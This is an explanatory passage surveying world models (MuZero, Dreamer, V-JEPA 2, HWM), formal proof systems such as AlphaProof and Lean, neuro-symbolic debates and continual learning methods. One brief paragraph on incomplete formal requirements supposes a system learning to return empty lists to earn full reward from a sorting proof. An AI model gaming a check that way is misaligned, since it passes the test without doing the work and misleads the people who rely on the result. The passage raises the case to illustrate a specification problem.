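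Unlike AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program, MuZero had to learn the rules of its games from play. It still matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. On the 57 standard Atari games, it beat the best model-free program in 42. Searching ahead when choosing a move helped much less in Atari than in Go. Atari scores leveled off at about 100 simulations, and the trained policy did well with only one. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model may be less accurate in Atari and that the policy had already learned what search would add. Search still mattered during training. In Ms. Pac-Man, the same network learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score when trained with a model-free objective.

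### Dreamer: practicing in imagination

If much of the benefit comes during training, a program could do all its planning there. That is roughly how Dreamer works, the algorithm that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, published in *Nature*. Its world model compresses each image into a short code and learns to predict the next code, the reward, and whether the episode will go on. Two further networks, an actor (the policy) and a critic, learn only from sequences that the world model imagines. Each sequence starts from a remembered situation and runs for 16 steps. The critic estimates everything after that, so in its simplest form the imagined return is

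$$\hat R = \sum_{t=0}^{15}\gamma^{t}\,\hat r_t + \gamma^{16}\, v(\hat s_{16})$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward and $v(\hat s_{16})$ the critic's estimate for the last imagined state. With Dreamer's discount factor of 0.997, a reward 16 steps away still counts for 95% of its value. Most of the future that matters therefore lies beyond the imagined sequence, and the critic has a lot of work to do. In the real environment Dreamer acts directly from the policy, with no lookahead at all.

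With a single configuration, Dreamer matched or beat specialized algorithms in most comparisons across more than 150 tasks. Its best-known result is in the video game Minecraft, where getting a diamond requires obtaining a sequence of 12 items, each needed for later ones, in a world that is different every time. Dreamer started with no human examples and received rewards only for obtaining these items. It found diamonds in every training run within 100 million steps, using one graphics processor for nine days. An earlier OpenAI system had needed recordings of human play and 720 processors for the same nine days. However, the researchers made the game easier by letting Dreamer craft items with a single command and break blocks faster. The 100 million steps also amount to months of play, whereas an experienced player finds a diamond in about 20 minutes.

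In the same experiments, preventing reward predictions from shaping the world model's internal codes hurt performance much less than preventing image reconstruction from shaping them. As with language models, most of what Dreamer learns comes from prediction, and reward guides how it uses that knowledge.

A successor, Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*), learned Minecraft solely from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, with no access to the game during training. Using ordinary mouse and keyboard controls, it found diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long episodes. That rate is low, but no previous agent had found diamonds after learning only from recordings. The results for the iron pickaxe, the last tool needed for a diamond, are more informative. Dreamer 4 made one in 29% of episodes, compared with 11% for an agent that started from Google's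 vision-language model Gemma 3 and imitated the same players. The world model also needed very little information about actions. With key presses for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, its accuracy in predicting the effects of actions improved by more than 80% as much as it did with key presses for all of them. This matters for any system meant to learn from ordinary video, which rarely includes a record of people's actions.

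### Predicting images or predicting abstractions

Dreamer 4 can display its imagined world as video, and a person can play inside it. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 offers more variety, generating a navigable scene from a written description. Such models are easy to inspect because viewers can easily see errors such as a vanishing wall. But as of late 2025, according to Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, Genie 3 allowed only camera movements and one general "interact" button, and models of its kind struggled with the exact physics of objects. They also often needed many processors to run one scene. Much of that computation is spent on details that don't matter for planning, such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

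The alternative is to predict an abstract description of the scene. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) for this purpose. In Meta's V-JEPA 2, an encoder turns the visible parts of a video into lists of numbers, and a predictor has to work out the numbers for the parts that the training program has hidden. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, write the loss as

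$$\left\| P_\phi\big(\Delta, E_\theta(x)\big) - E_{\bar\theta}(y) \right\|_1$$

where $x$ is the video with pieces missing, $y$ the complete video, $\Delta$ marks which pieces are missing, and the bars mean the sum of absolute differences. There is an obvious way to cheat. If the encoder gave the same numbers for every video, prediction would be perfect and useless. To prevent this, the target comes from a second encoder $E_{\bar\theta}$, a slowly updated average of the first, and the gradient doesn't pass through it. The encoder is then free to drop whatever is unpredictable, such as the flutter of leaves, while keeping the path of a moving ball.

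Meta trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, which shows how scenes change but not how a robot's commands affect them. The team then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm, together with the arm's movements. To plan, the system encodes a photograph of the goal and searches for movements whose predicted result is close to that encoding. It evaluates 800 random candidates, keeps the best, samples new ones around them, and repeats this ten times. The arm makes only the first movement, and then the system takes a new camera image and plans again.

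The team tested it on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a policy trained by imitation that has no world model.

| Task (20 trials each) | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
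| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

These are good results for 62 hours of robot data and no practice in either laboratory, but the system had some help. For the pick-and-place tasks, people supplied two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and the system switched between goals on a fixed schedule. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked. The rows are hard to compare with each other because the system succeeded more often with the box in the full task than in grasping alone, even though the full task includes a grasp.

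In one of the laboratories, the team also planned with Cosmos, Nvidia's image-generating model. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, and never completed a pick-and-place task. This result favors abstract prediction for planning, but Cosmos was not designed for this use, and it was so slow that the team could consider only a tenth as many candidate movements with it. Dreamer 4, a later model that also generates images, can run in real time on one processor, so the slowness of image generation may be temporary.

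### When small errors add up

Any world model will sometimes predict wrongly, and a long plan feeds each prediction into the next. As in an agent's hundred-step task, if errors are independent, 99% accuracy per step leaves only a 37% chance ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$) that all 100 steps are right. Even at 99.9% per step, the chance falls to 37% after 1,000 steps. Real errors are usually not independent. If a model wrongly predicts that a cup will tip over, it makes its next predictions from a situation that will never occur, and those are likely to be worse. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still lists compounding error among the persistent challenges.

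LeCun has also used this arithmetic against language models, arguing that a system that writes one token at a time must eventually drift off course. But the calculation treats every error as permanent. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten, the rate of lasting errors is 0.1%, and the chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Reasoning models must do something like this. DeepSeek's first reasoning model solved 77.9% of competition problems with solutions thousands of tokens long. If every mistake were fatal, 5,000-token solutions could succeed that often only if the model made fewer than one mistake per 20,000 tokens, yet these models visibly make mistakes and start over.

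Robots can correct prediction errors by using new camera images. V-JEPA 2-AC replans after every movement, so an error in predicting the fifth step does no harm if the camera shows the true situation by then. Training can also help a model cope with its own errors. Adding a little noise to the earlier frames during training teaches Dreamer 4 to continue from slightly faulty frames like those it generates.

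However, an agent can correct an error only if it notices the error and can undo the damage. Errors are easy to notice when a unit test fails, but hard to notice when a business plan rests on a false assumption. Some damage can't be undone, such as when a robot drops a glass and breaks it.

### Do language models already contain world models?

A language model may have learned to simulate an environment even though its developers didn't train a separate part to do so. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that text is full of events, actions and consequences, so predicting the next token sometimes means predicting what an action leads to. For example, a model can more easily predict the next sentence of a story about a dropped glass if it represents the fact that glass can break when it hits the floor.

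There is also a mathematical argument that capable agents must have such knowledge. Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in 2025 that anyone can recover a world model from the choices of a sufficiently general agent. Their agent pursues goals made up of as many as $n$ steps, and for every such goal its chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible. The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that a door jams with some unknown probability when pushed. The agent gets a goal that it can fulfill in two ways: push the door 100 times and have it jam at most $r$ times, or push it 100 times and have it jam more than $r$ times. Its first action shows which way it has chosen. If the door jams 30% of the time, a good agent will switch from one bet to the other when $r$ is near 30, and so its choices give away the probability. For a transition with true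 probability $P$, the error of the estimate $\hat P$ is at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $P = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this is about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and 0.02 for goals of 1,001 steps. An agent that pursues only immediate goals need not have a world model.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, that its rules never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. These are strong assumptions, and a kitchen violates all of them. Burning food, for example, can't be undone, so some earlier states can't be reached again. The theorem also doesn't establish that the agent plans. It shows that the agent's behavior as a whole contains information about how the environment works, which would also be true of an enormous table of correct choices. Still, it suggests that a system is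 unlikely to become good at arbitrary long tasks while knowing nothing about how the world works.

Experiments show that a network can predict well without learning a coherent world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan. Nearly every turn the networks generated was legal, but the street map reconstructed from their output contained impossible streets, some of them passing over others. When the researchers added a 1% chance of a forced detour at each turn, the share of valid routes from a network trained on shortest routes fell from nearly all to about two-thirds. A network trained on random routes coped much better, probably because its training data covered far more of the city. In a later study, *What Has a Foundation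 Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues trained a transformer that predicted the orbits of planets very accurately. When they trained it further to predict the forces involved, the law implied by its answers was nothing like Newton's and differed from one sample of data to another.

These findings are consistent with the theorem. The taxi network was good at one narrow task and failed when conditions changed, as expected of an agent without a sound model. The results show that a high score on familiar cases is poor evidence of a coherent model. They don't establish how coherent the models inside today's leading systems are, because the networks tested were small and trained on a single kind of data.

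LeCun argues against training on text alone because text only describes the world. In Zidan and colleagues' version of this argument, language models lack a grounded understanding of continuous physical reality and a lasting representation of its state, and they struggle with the long-horizon planning that animals do routinely. LeCun has left Meta and founded AMI Labs to pursue an alternative to text-only training. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman tackles AI's missing link* that LeCun rejects the idea that enlarging language models will be enough to reach general intelligence.

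Recent systems weaken part of this argument. The leading ones now train on images as well as text, and reinforcement learning exposes them to the results of their own actions. They complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day, which is evidence against a general inability to plan. The argument holds up better for physical tasks, since agents have been far weaker at manual work than at programming. But models first trained on language and images can become fairly capable at physical tasks once they are trained on robot data. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a paper from Meta and several universities, compares a planner called HWM with such models on a real robot arm. The best of these models, following written instructions, placed a cup in 68% of trials and a box in 36%. HWM, working from a photograph of the goal, achieved 70% and 60% with about 1/77 of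 the training data. The evidence therefore supports LeCun more on efficiency than on the limits of language-based systems.

### Planning on several time scales

HWM addresses a weakness in planning that better predictions alone would not fix. In the same trials, V-JEPA 2-AC worked without the intermediate photographs that people had supplied before, and it never placed either object. To move a cup across a table, the arm must first go down and grasp it, which can make the scene look less like the goal. A planner that chooses only actions that make the scene look more like the goal will avoid that step. Looking further ahead would help, but the number of plans grows exponentially: with ten possible actions per step, there are 100,000 plans of five steps and $10^{20}$ plans of twenty.

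HWM therefore uses two world models. A slow one predicts in large jumps and proposes an intermediate state, and a fast one finds the small movements that lead there. LeCun suggested such a hierarchy in 2022 as part of a larger design but, as *VJEPA* (2026) notes, did not specify how to train it. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, supplies a training method in which each level also has its own abstract description. For a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, the upper levels dropped information about the legs but kept the robot's position, which route planning depends on. Using three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73% with less computation. However, the approach needs long recordings, and adding a third level reduced performance on a block-pushing task with short ones. On real-robot data, the team tested only how well the plans matched recorded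 movements.

An upper level can also set a subgoal that the lower level can't reach. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (He, Hu et al., 2026) uses the results of real attempts to train the upper level to predict where the planner below it will end up. If a cup blocks a drawer, the system learns that pulling the drawer won't open it, and moves the cup first. Across six tasks on a real arm, it succeeded in 64 of 120 trials, compared with 26 before practice and 24 for V-JEPA 2-AC. On LIBERO-Long, a set of longer simulated tasks, its success rate was 50.7%, compared with 11.6% for V-JEPA 2-AC, after about 10,000 practice episodes for each set of tasks.

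This is fast progress for one year, mostly from arranging known parts in a new way. But the system of He and colleagues still succeeded half the time only up to a distance of 179 control steps, each a small movement of the arm. Oh still lists hierarchical reasoning and long-horizon planning among the major challenges, and Zhu names high-level reasoning as an open problem for world models. None of these robot systems could plan a house move, which requires a single plan for choosing a date, ordering the packing and gripping each glass.

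## Programs, proof checkers and other symbolic tools

A learned world model is never exactly right, so a long plan can fail because of a small error near its start. Symbolic methods, such as long division, computer programs, logical rules and mathematical proofs, don't have this problem because they apply explicit rules to explicit symbols, and anyone can check each step exactly. If every step of a thousand-step proof follows the rules, its conclusion is as certain as its assumptions.

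Much early AI research relied on symbolic methods alone. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, explain why that wasn't enough. Nobody can write down everything a program would need to know about a kitchen, many useful facts are only usually true, and images contain too much detail for logical rules. Even a 16-by-16-pixel black-and-white image has $2^{256}$ possible forms. Neural networks handle images and loose regularities well, but they produce probabilities and may assign some probability to answers that break a known rule.

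Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for about thirty years that neural networks must be combined with symbolic methods to reason reliably, an approach called neuro-symbolic AI. For example, a network that has learned addition from examples may fail on numbers longer than any it trained on, while a ten-line program can add numbers of any length. Belle and Marcus think the combination is probably necessary for progress, but not sufficient.

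### How AlphaProof finds a proof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof joins a neural network to Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, checks whether a proof is valid. People usually build a proof out of tactics, commands that each change what remains to be proved. Take the statement that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true:

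| Left to prove | Proposed tactic | Lean's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| If P and Q, then Q and P | Assume "P and Q" | Accepted |
| Q and P | Split into two goals | Accepted |
| Q | Use the first half of the assumption | Rejected: the first half is P |
| Q | Use the second half | Accepted, goal closed |
| P | Use the first half | Accepted, proof complete |

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how AlphaProof turns proving theorems in Lean into a game. The position is the list of assumptions and remaining goals, and a move is a tactic. A network with 3 billion weights takes the position as input, proposes tactics and estimates how much work is left. A tree search, related to MuZero's, then tries the proposals. MuZero has to predict the position after each move, while AlphaProof runs the tactic in Lean and gets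 the exact result. Its search can therefore go a hundred steps deep without accumulating error about the state of the proof.

Each tactic costs one point until Lean confirms a complete proof, so shorter proofs earn more. If a tactic splits the goal into parts, AlphaProof has to prove all of them, but only the longest branch counts:

$$G(s) = -1 + \min_i G(s_i)$$

Here $G(s)$ is the total reward from situation $s$ onward, the $s_i$ are the parts that remain after the tactic is applied, and $G$ is 0 when nothing remains to prove. Not counting the rejected attempt, the proof in the table scores −3. Suppose one way of splitting a problem leaves parts that need 2 and 9 tactics, and another leaves parts that need 5 and 6. Both splits leave parts that need 11 tactics in total, but the first scores −10 and the second −7. Training therefore favors splits into parts of similar difficulty.

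AlphaProof's training stages follow the same order as a language model's. The network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then imitated some 300,000 steps from human proofs in Lean, and finally learned from reward. This last stage needed far more formal problems than people had written, so DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Mistranslations did little harm, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statement, and Lean could still check the attempt.

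For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains while working on them, by generating variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and applying reinforcement learning to those. On past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (excluding geometry), it solved 33.2% with two minutes of computing on one of Google's AI chips. Increasing the computing 360-fold, to twelve hours, raised this by 10.5 percentage points to 43.7%. A further 1,000-fold increase, to 500 chip-days of extra training per problem, raised it by 14.6 points to 58.3%.

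At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with a separate geometry program, it earned a silver-medal score. Each solution took AlphaProof two to three days, far longer than the contestants had. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, because a mistranslation would have led AlphaProof to solve the wrong problem.

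### Fermat's Last Theorem and the Unique Games Conjecture

*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that AxiomProver solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a difficult undergraduate contest, and that some such systems then formalized solutions to open research problems. In May 2026, a DeepMind team used a system called AlphaProof Nexus to settle nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The system wrote all nine proofs in Lean, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*.

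The largest Lean proof so far is of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after a reviewer found a serious gap in his earlier version. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's Claude rewrote a simplified form of his argument in Lean in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

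The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after the team switched to Prove2Me, a platform whose builders include members of DAPLab (2026), a group at Columbia University. Prove2Me stores every statement in a graph that records which theorems depend on which. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and Lean then checked the proof. An agent could build on another agent's theorem without rereading its proof. At the end, a separate program confirmed that the final theorem matched the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Mathlib, Lean's main public library.

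The Unique Games Conjecture, by contrast, was an open problem. It involves puzzles in which each point in a network must be given a color, and each line between two points has a rule that fixes the color at one end once the other end has a color. If some coloring satisfies every rule, it is easy to find by trying each color for one point and following the lines. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which no coloring satisfies every rule. It implies that, with enough colors, it is NP-hard to distinguish a puzzle where 99% of the rules can be satisfied together from one where at most 1% can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Many results about the limits of approximation depended on the conjecture.

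On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a proof by an internal model, along with a Lean version. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that no human seemed to have understood the proof yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward a proof for years. She found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, and described its central idea as "some crazy recursive construction". Lean let mathematicians accept this theorem before they could follow its proof, whereas in the Fermat project it had confirmed an argument that experts already understood.

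The proof was one of 372 results in the release. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted complete Lean certificates for 42% of them. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which is not unusual for new mathematics. According to the note accompanying the papers, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), some of the results without a Lean version could have problems.

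Like all software, Lean has bugs. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a tiny fake proof that Lean accepted because of a flaw, since patched. Checking a proof with a second, independently written program is a good safeguard because both programs are unlikely to have the same bug. Anthropic used two external checkers on its proof.

### A puzzle solver without a neural network

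All these systems use a neural network to suggest ideas. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) built AlexNot to find out how far symbolic methods get without a neural network, and tested it on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after a hidden change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid.

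AlexNot searches for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. If the hidden rule is to mirror the grid, the program "flip left to right" is short and works on any grid. A program that lists the color of every output square also reproduces the examples, but it is much longer, as long as the examples, and doesn't help with a new grid. AlexNot generates programs, keeps and varies the ones that compress the examples best, and repeats. Handwritten pattern detectors for basic concepts such as counting and movement guide the search.

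It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles, using about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger then combined it with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the leaderboard of the contest site Kaggle. They report that the combination beats either system alone.

This is decent evidence that the two methods solve partly different puzzles. It's weaker evidence that combining neural and symbolic methods has a special benefit, because two neural systems with different weaknesses can also help each other. For example, if two solvers get 10% and 25% of puzzles right and their successes are independent, at least one of them succeeds on 32.5% ($1 - 0.9 \times 0.75$). The difference between 13.33% and 31.53% doesn't measure NVARC's contribution, because the two scores come from different sets of puzzles.

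Large neural models have since far exceeded both scores, so high scores on these puzzles don't require a purely symbolic solver. But those models use enormous amounts of training data and computing. AlexNot had no such training data, though people had given it concepts that suit the puzzles. Its main advantages are its low price and that anyone can read the program behind an answer. Case and Danger themselves argue against a return to purely symbolic AI.

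### A hybrid mind or a network with tools

In a May 2026 post, Marcus (2026) called the AI companies' use of scaffolds and neuro-symbolic tools "absolute vindication" of his views. Belle and Marcus count AlphaProof and language models that run code as neuro-symbolic, but in a footnote they leave open whether attaching a Python interpreter counts in quite the same way as attaching a logic solver. If any use of a program counts, almost every current agent is a hybrid, and it's hard to imagine what result could have counted against the claim.

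Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, holds that general methods given more computing power eventually beat knowledge built in by hand. He told *Nature* that adding a handcrafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". LeCun has called neuro-symbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Someone who shares their doubts could describe the mathematical results as a general network using tools, and argue that a network can benefit from symbolic tools without having them built in, as an accountant benefits from a spreadsheet.

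The shift from AlphaProof to the systems of 2026 favors this second description in one respect. AlphaProof's designers built Lean and a tree search into a system that only proved theorems. The Fermat agents ran on a general-purpose model, according to Anthropic, and Lean remained an outside program. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Neither case supports the idea that developers must build symbolic machinery into the network.

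But the outside programs mattered a great deal. The Fermat project struggled before Prove2Me and succeeded with it. This was not a controlled experiment, but Prove2Me provided a precise record of 30,000 statements and their links, which the earlier attempts had lacked. Anthropic adds that Claude seems to use partial Lean proofs to test its own ideas when it looks for new results. It is harder to judge how much OpenAI's model depended on such help, because the company published its prompts for only ten results.

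The evidence therefore strongly supports the modest form of Marcus's claim, that networks reason more reliably with exact tools. The stronger form, that networks can't reason well unless symbols are part of their design, is less well supported than it was. Proof checkers, tree search and reinforcement learning all existed before anyone combined them, so the combination needed no new kind of component.

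### When nobody can state the problem

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to decide whether the statement expresses what they meant. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement fits on one line. Many of the problems in OpenAI's release depend on longer chains of definitions, and Leech and colleagues noted four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the originals.

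Errors of this kind are easy to make even in simple cases. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts a list, and asks for a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass, because an empty list is trivially in order. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A system trained on the incomplete requirement could learn to return empty lists and receive full reward, with a valid proof each time.

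Nobody knows how to write formal requirements for much of what people do. A contract has to be fair and an apology has to be sincere, but no formal definition of either would satisfy everyone concerned. Even when a requirement can be written, a proof may depend on facts that someone has to check. A program can prove that a recipe contains no nuts if the ingredient list is correct, but somebody still has to make sure the list matches the actual ingredients. The same gaps in knowledge held back the purely logical systems of early AI.

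Mathematics has a version of the problem too, since Lean checks whether a theorem has been proved, not whether it is important. Hubert and colleagues note that research often requires new concepts as well as proofs, and they regard mathematical taste as an open question. The 2026 proofs have made the need for new concepts a less severe limit, because the model behind the Unique Games proof produced a new construction. But a person, Subhash Khot, had already stated the conjecture precisely.

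## Learning in the weights after deployment

An agent that spends a day finding a proof in Lean finishes with the same weights it started with. Continual learning aims to change this, so that a system improves from experience throughout its life while keeping what it learned before. The obvious approach is to keep running gradient descent on whatever the model encounters in use, but this causes two separate problems in an ordinary network. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities when the network trains on something new. Loss of plasticity is a gradual decline in the network's ability to learn anything new.

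### Two tasks in one set of weights

A network uses the same weights for every task, and gradient descent lowers only the loss on the current training data. Suppose a network has a single weight $w$, and the loss is $(w-1)^2$ on task A and $(w-3)^2$ on task B. Training on A ends at $w = 1$. Training on B then moves the weight to 3, which raises the loss on A from 0 to 4, because B's gradient contains no information about A.

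One could add a penalty for leaving the old value and minimize $(w-3)^2 + (w-1)^2$, but the minimum is at $w = 2$, which is wrong for both tasks. This conflict has no solution with one weight, but real networks have many weights and usually many settings that do a task equally well. Suppose the network has a second weight, and task A still requires $w_1 = 1$ for any value of $w_2$, while task B requires $w_1 + w_2 = 3$. Training on A leaves the weights at 1 and 0. Plain gradient descent on B then raises both equally and stops at 2 and 1, which is wrong for A, although 1 and 2 would have satisfied both tasks. Adding an equal penalty on changes to both weights gives about 1.67 and 0.67, which is again wrong for both tasks.

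The penalty needs to be larger for the weights that A depends on. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, turned this idea into a method called elastic weight consolidation. While the network learns task B, it minimizes

$$\text{loss on B} \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - a_i)^2$$

Here $w_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, $a_i$ is its value after training on A, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. $F_i$ estimates how sharply A's loss curves upward as weight $i$ moves away from $a_i$, so the penalty is strongest for the weights whose changes would most harm performance on A. In the example, $F$ is 2 for the first weight and 0 for the second, so the first stays at 1 and the second is free to move to 2.

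The DeepMind team tested this on handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels in a different fixed way for each task. A network trained with plain gradient descent forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally protected the first task much better but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. With elastic weight consolidation, the network learned a long series of tasks with only a modest rise in errors. The team also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, counting each game as at most 1 point. With plain gradient descent the total stayed below 1, whereas agents using elastic weight consolidation learned to play several games. These agents also had a module for recognizing the current game and a few weights reserved for each one.

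The method still has to trade stability (keeping old abilities) against plasticity (learning new ones), and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Each new task adds penalties for changing the weights, and a network that preserves all its old abilities has little capacity left to learn.

### Networks that gradually stop learning

Networks also lose plasticity when nothing protects their old abilities. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024) using ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They paired its 1,000 classes to make a long series of tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, the network made 250 passes through 1,200 training images and then classified 200 new ones. The tasks don't get harder, so falling accuracy means the network is learning less well. Its accuracy reached 88% on early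 tasks, but by the 2,000th task it was hardly better than a linear model, which has no hidden layers, and at some learning rates it was worse.

Forgetting can't explain this, because each test covered only what the network had just been trained on. In a second experiment, the researchers added new classes of images five at a time and kept the old classes in the training data. Earlier training helped the network at first, but by the time it had all 100 classes, its accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch on all of them. The problem was more serious for a simulated walking robot, whose performance improved for about 3 million steps of reinforcement learning and then collapsed, even though nothing in its environment had changed.

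Inside these networks, many units (the artificial neurons) had become dormant, producing almost no output, and the weights had often grown large. A new network starts with small random weights, which give it a variety of units for gradient descent to build on. Training gradually uses up this variety. The remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps putting some back. It runs ordinary gradient descent but also keeps a usefulness score for each unit:

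$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h| \sum_k |w_k|$$

where $h$ is the unit's current output and the $w_k$ are the weights that carry it to the next layer. A unit scores low if it is rarely active or if the next layer gives its output little weight. From time to time, the algorithm takes the lowest-scoring unit, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The fresh unit therefore doesn't disturb the network's output at first. It has a score of zero, so the algorithm exempts it from replacement until it has had time to become useful. In a layer of 512 units, the researchers replaced about one unit every 200 updates. This eliminated the loss of plasticity in the experiment with 100 classes, and it gave the best results of any method on the ImageNet tasks.

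Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent is not enough and that lasting learning needs a random component. Their results support this only partly. L2 regularization, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, has no random component, but the network trained with it kept improving over at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. It worked less well for the robot, where it left the weights too small for decisive movements. Continual backpropagation also has no specific mechanism to protect old abilities, so a complete system would still need a way to limit forgetting.

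In 2024, the researchers considered a systematic study of large language models too expensive. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) studied smaller ones, with 5 to 314 million weights, not counting the table that stores the vocabulary. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens of English, then on as much Chinese, and so on through eight languages, before starting the cycle again with fresh text. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

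All the models eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest did so right after the first cycle, while one with 83 million weights got worse only after the seventh. The onset followed a power law:

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5}\, P^{\,0.8269}$$

where $P$ is the number of weights and $T$ the number of 5-billion-token tasks before the decline begins. For a model with a billion weights, this gives 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, and for one with 7 billion, about 9 trillion tokens. Doubling the size of a model delays the decline by a factor of 1.8, so size helps but can't prevent it. Three of the smaller models also declined when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, as in ordinary pretraining.

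The effect was small, however, and the formula suggests that the largest models aren't close to the limit. For 100 billion weights, far outside the range tested, it gives a limit of about 80 trillion tokens, more than five times what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. So loss of plasticity probably isn't what stops today's leading models from learning on the job, though it could matter for a system that learns for decades. How to prevent it at this scale is less clear. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggest continual backpropagation as one possibility but did not try it. They also mention a remedy that other researchers tested on models with more than a billion weights, but only on eight tasks, perhaps too few for the problem to appear.

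### Replay and add-on weights

The simplest defense against forgetting is replay, which mixes old data with the new. In the two-weight example, training on A and B together finds the settings 1 and 2 without any springs. Kirkpatrick and colleagues thought replay impractical for large numbers of tasks, because the stored data would grow with them. For language models, this worry seems exaggerated. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with models of 405 million and 10 billion weights. A small share of replayed data and a learning rate that rose again at the start let the models learn a new body of text with almost no loss of performance on the old one. OpenAI did something similar with InstructGPT when it mixed pretraining updates into the reward training.

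Replay changes all the weights in a separate training run, so it suits a company preparing the next version of a model better than an agent in the middle of a job. Later training stages still cause forgetting. According to Hou and colleagues, repeated fine-tuning of models with 1 to 7 billion weights eroded their knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, and the larger models lost more. Some of the knowledge that seemed lost was still there, but the model had stopped applying it to the old task. Freezing the lowest layers largely prevented this problem. The survey also reports that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than imitation. That makes sense, because a model that trains on its own answers doesn't have to change its behavior much.

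Another option is to leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on. The usual form is low-rank adaptation (LoRA):

$$W' = W + BA$$

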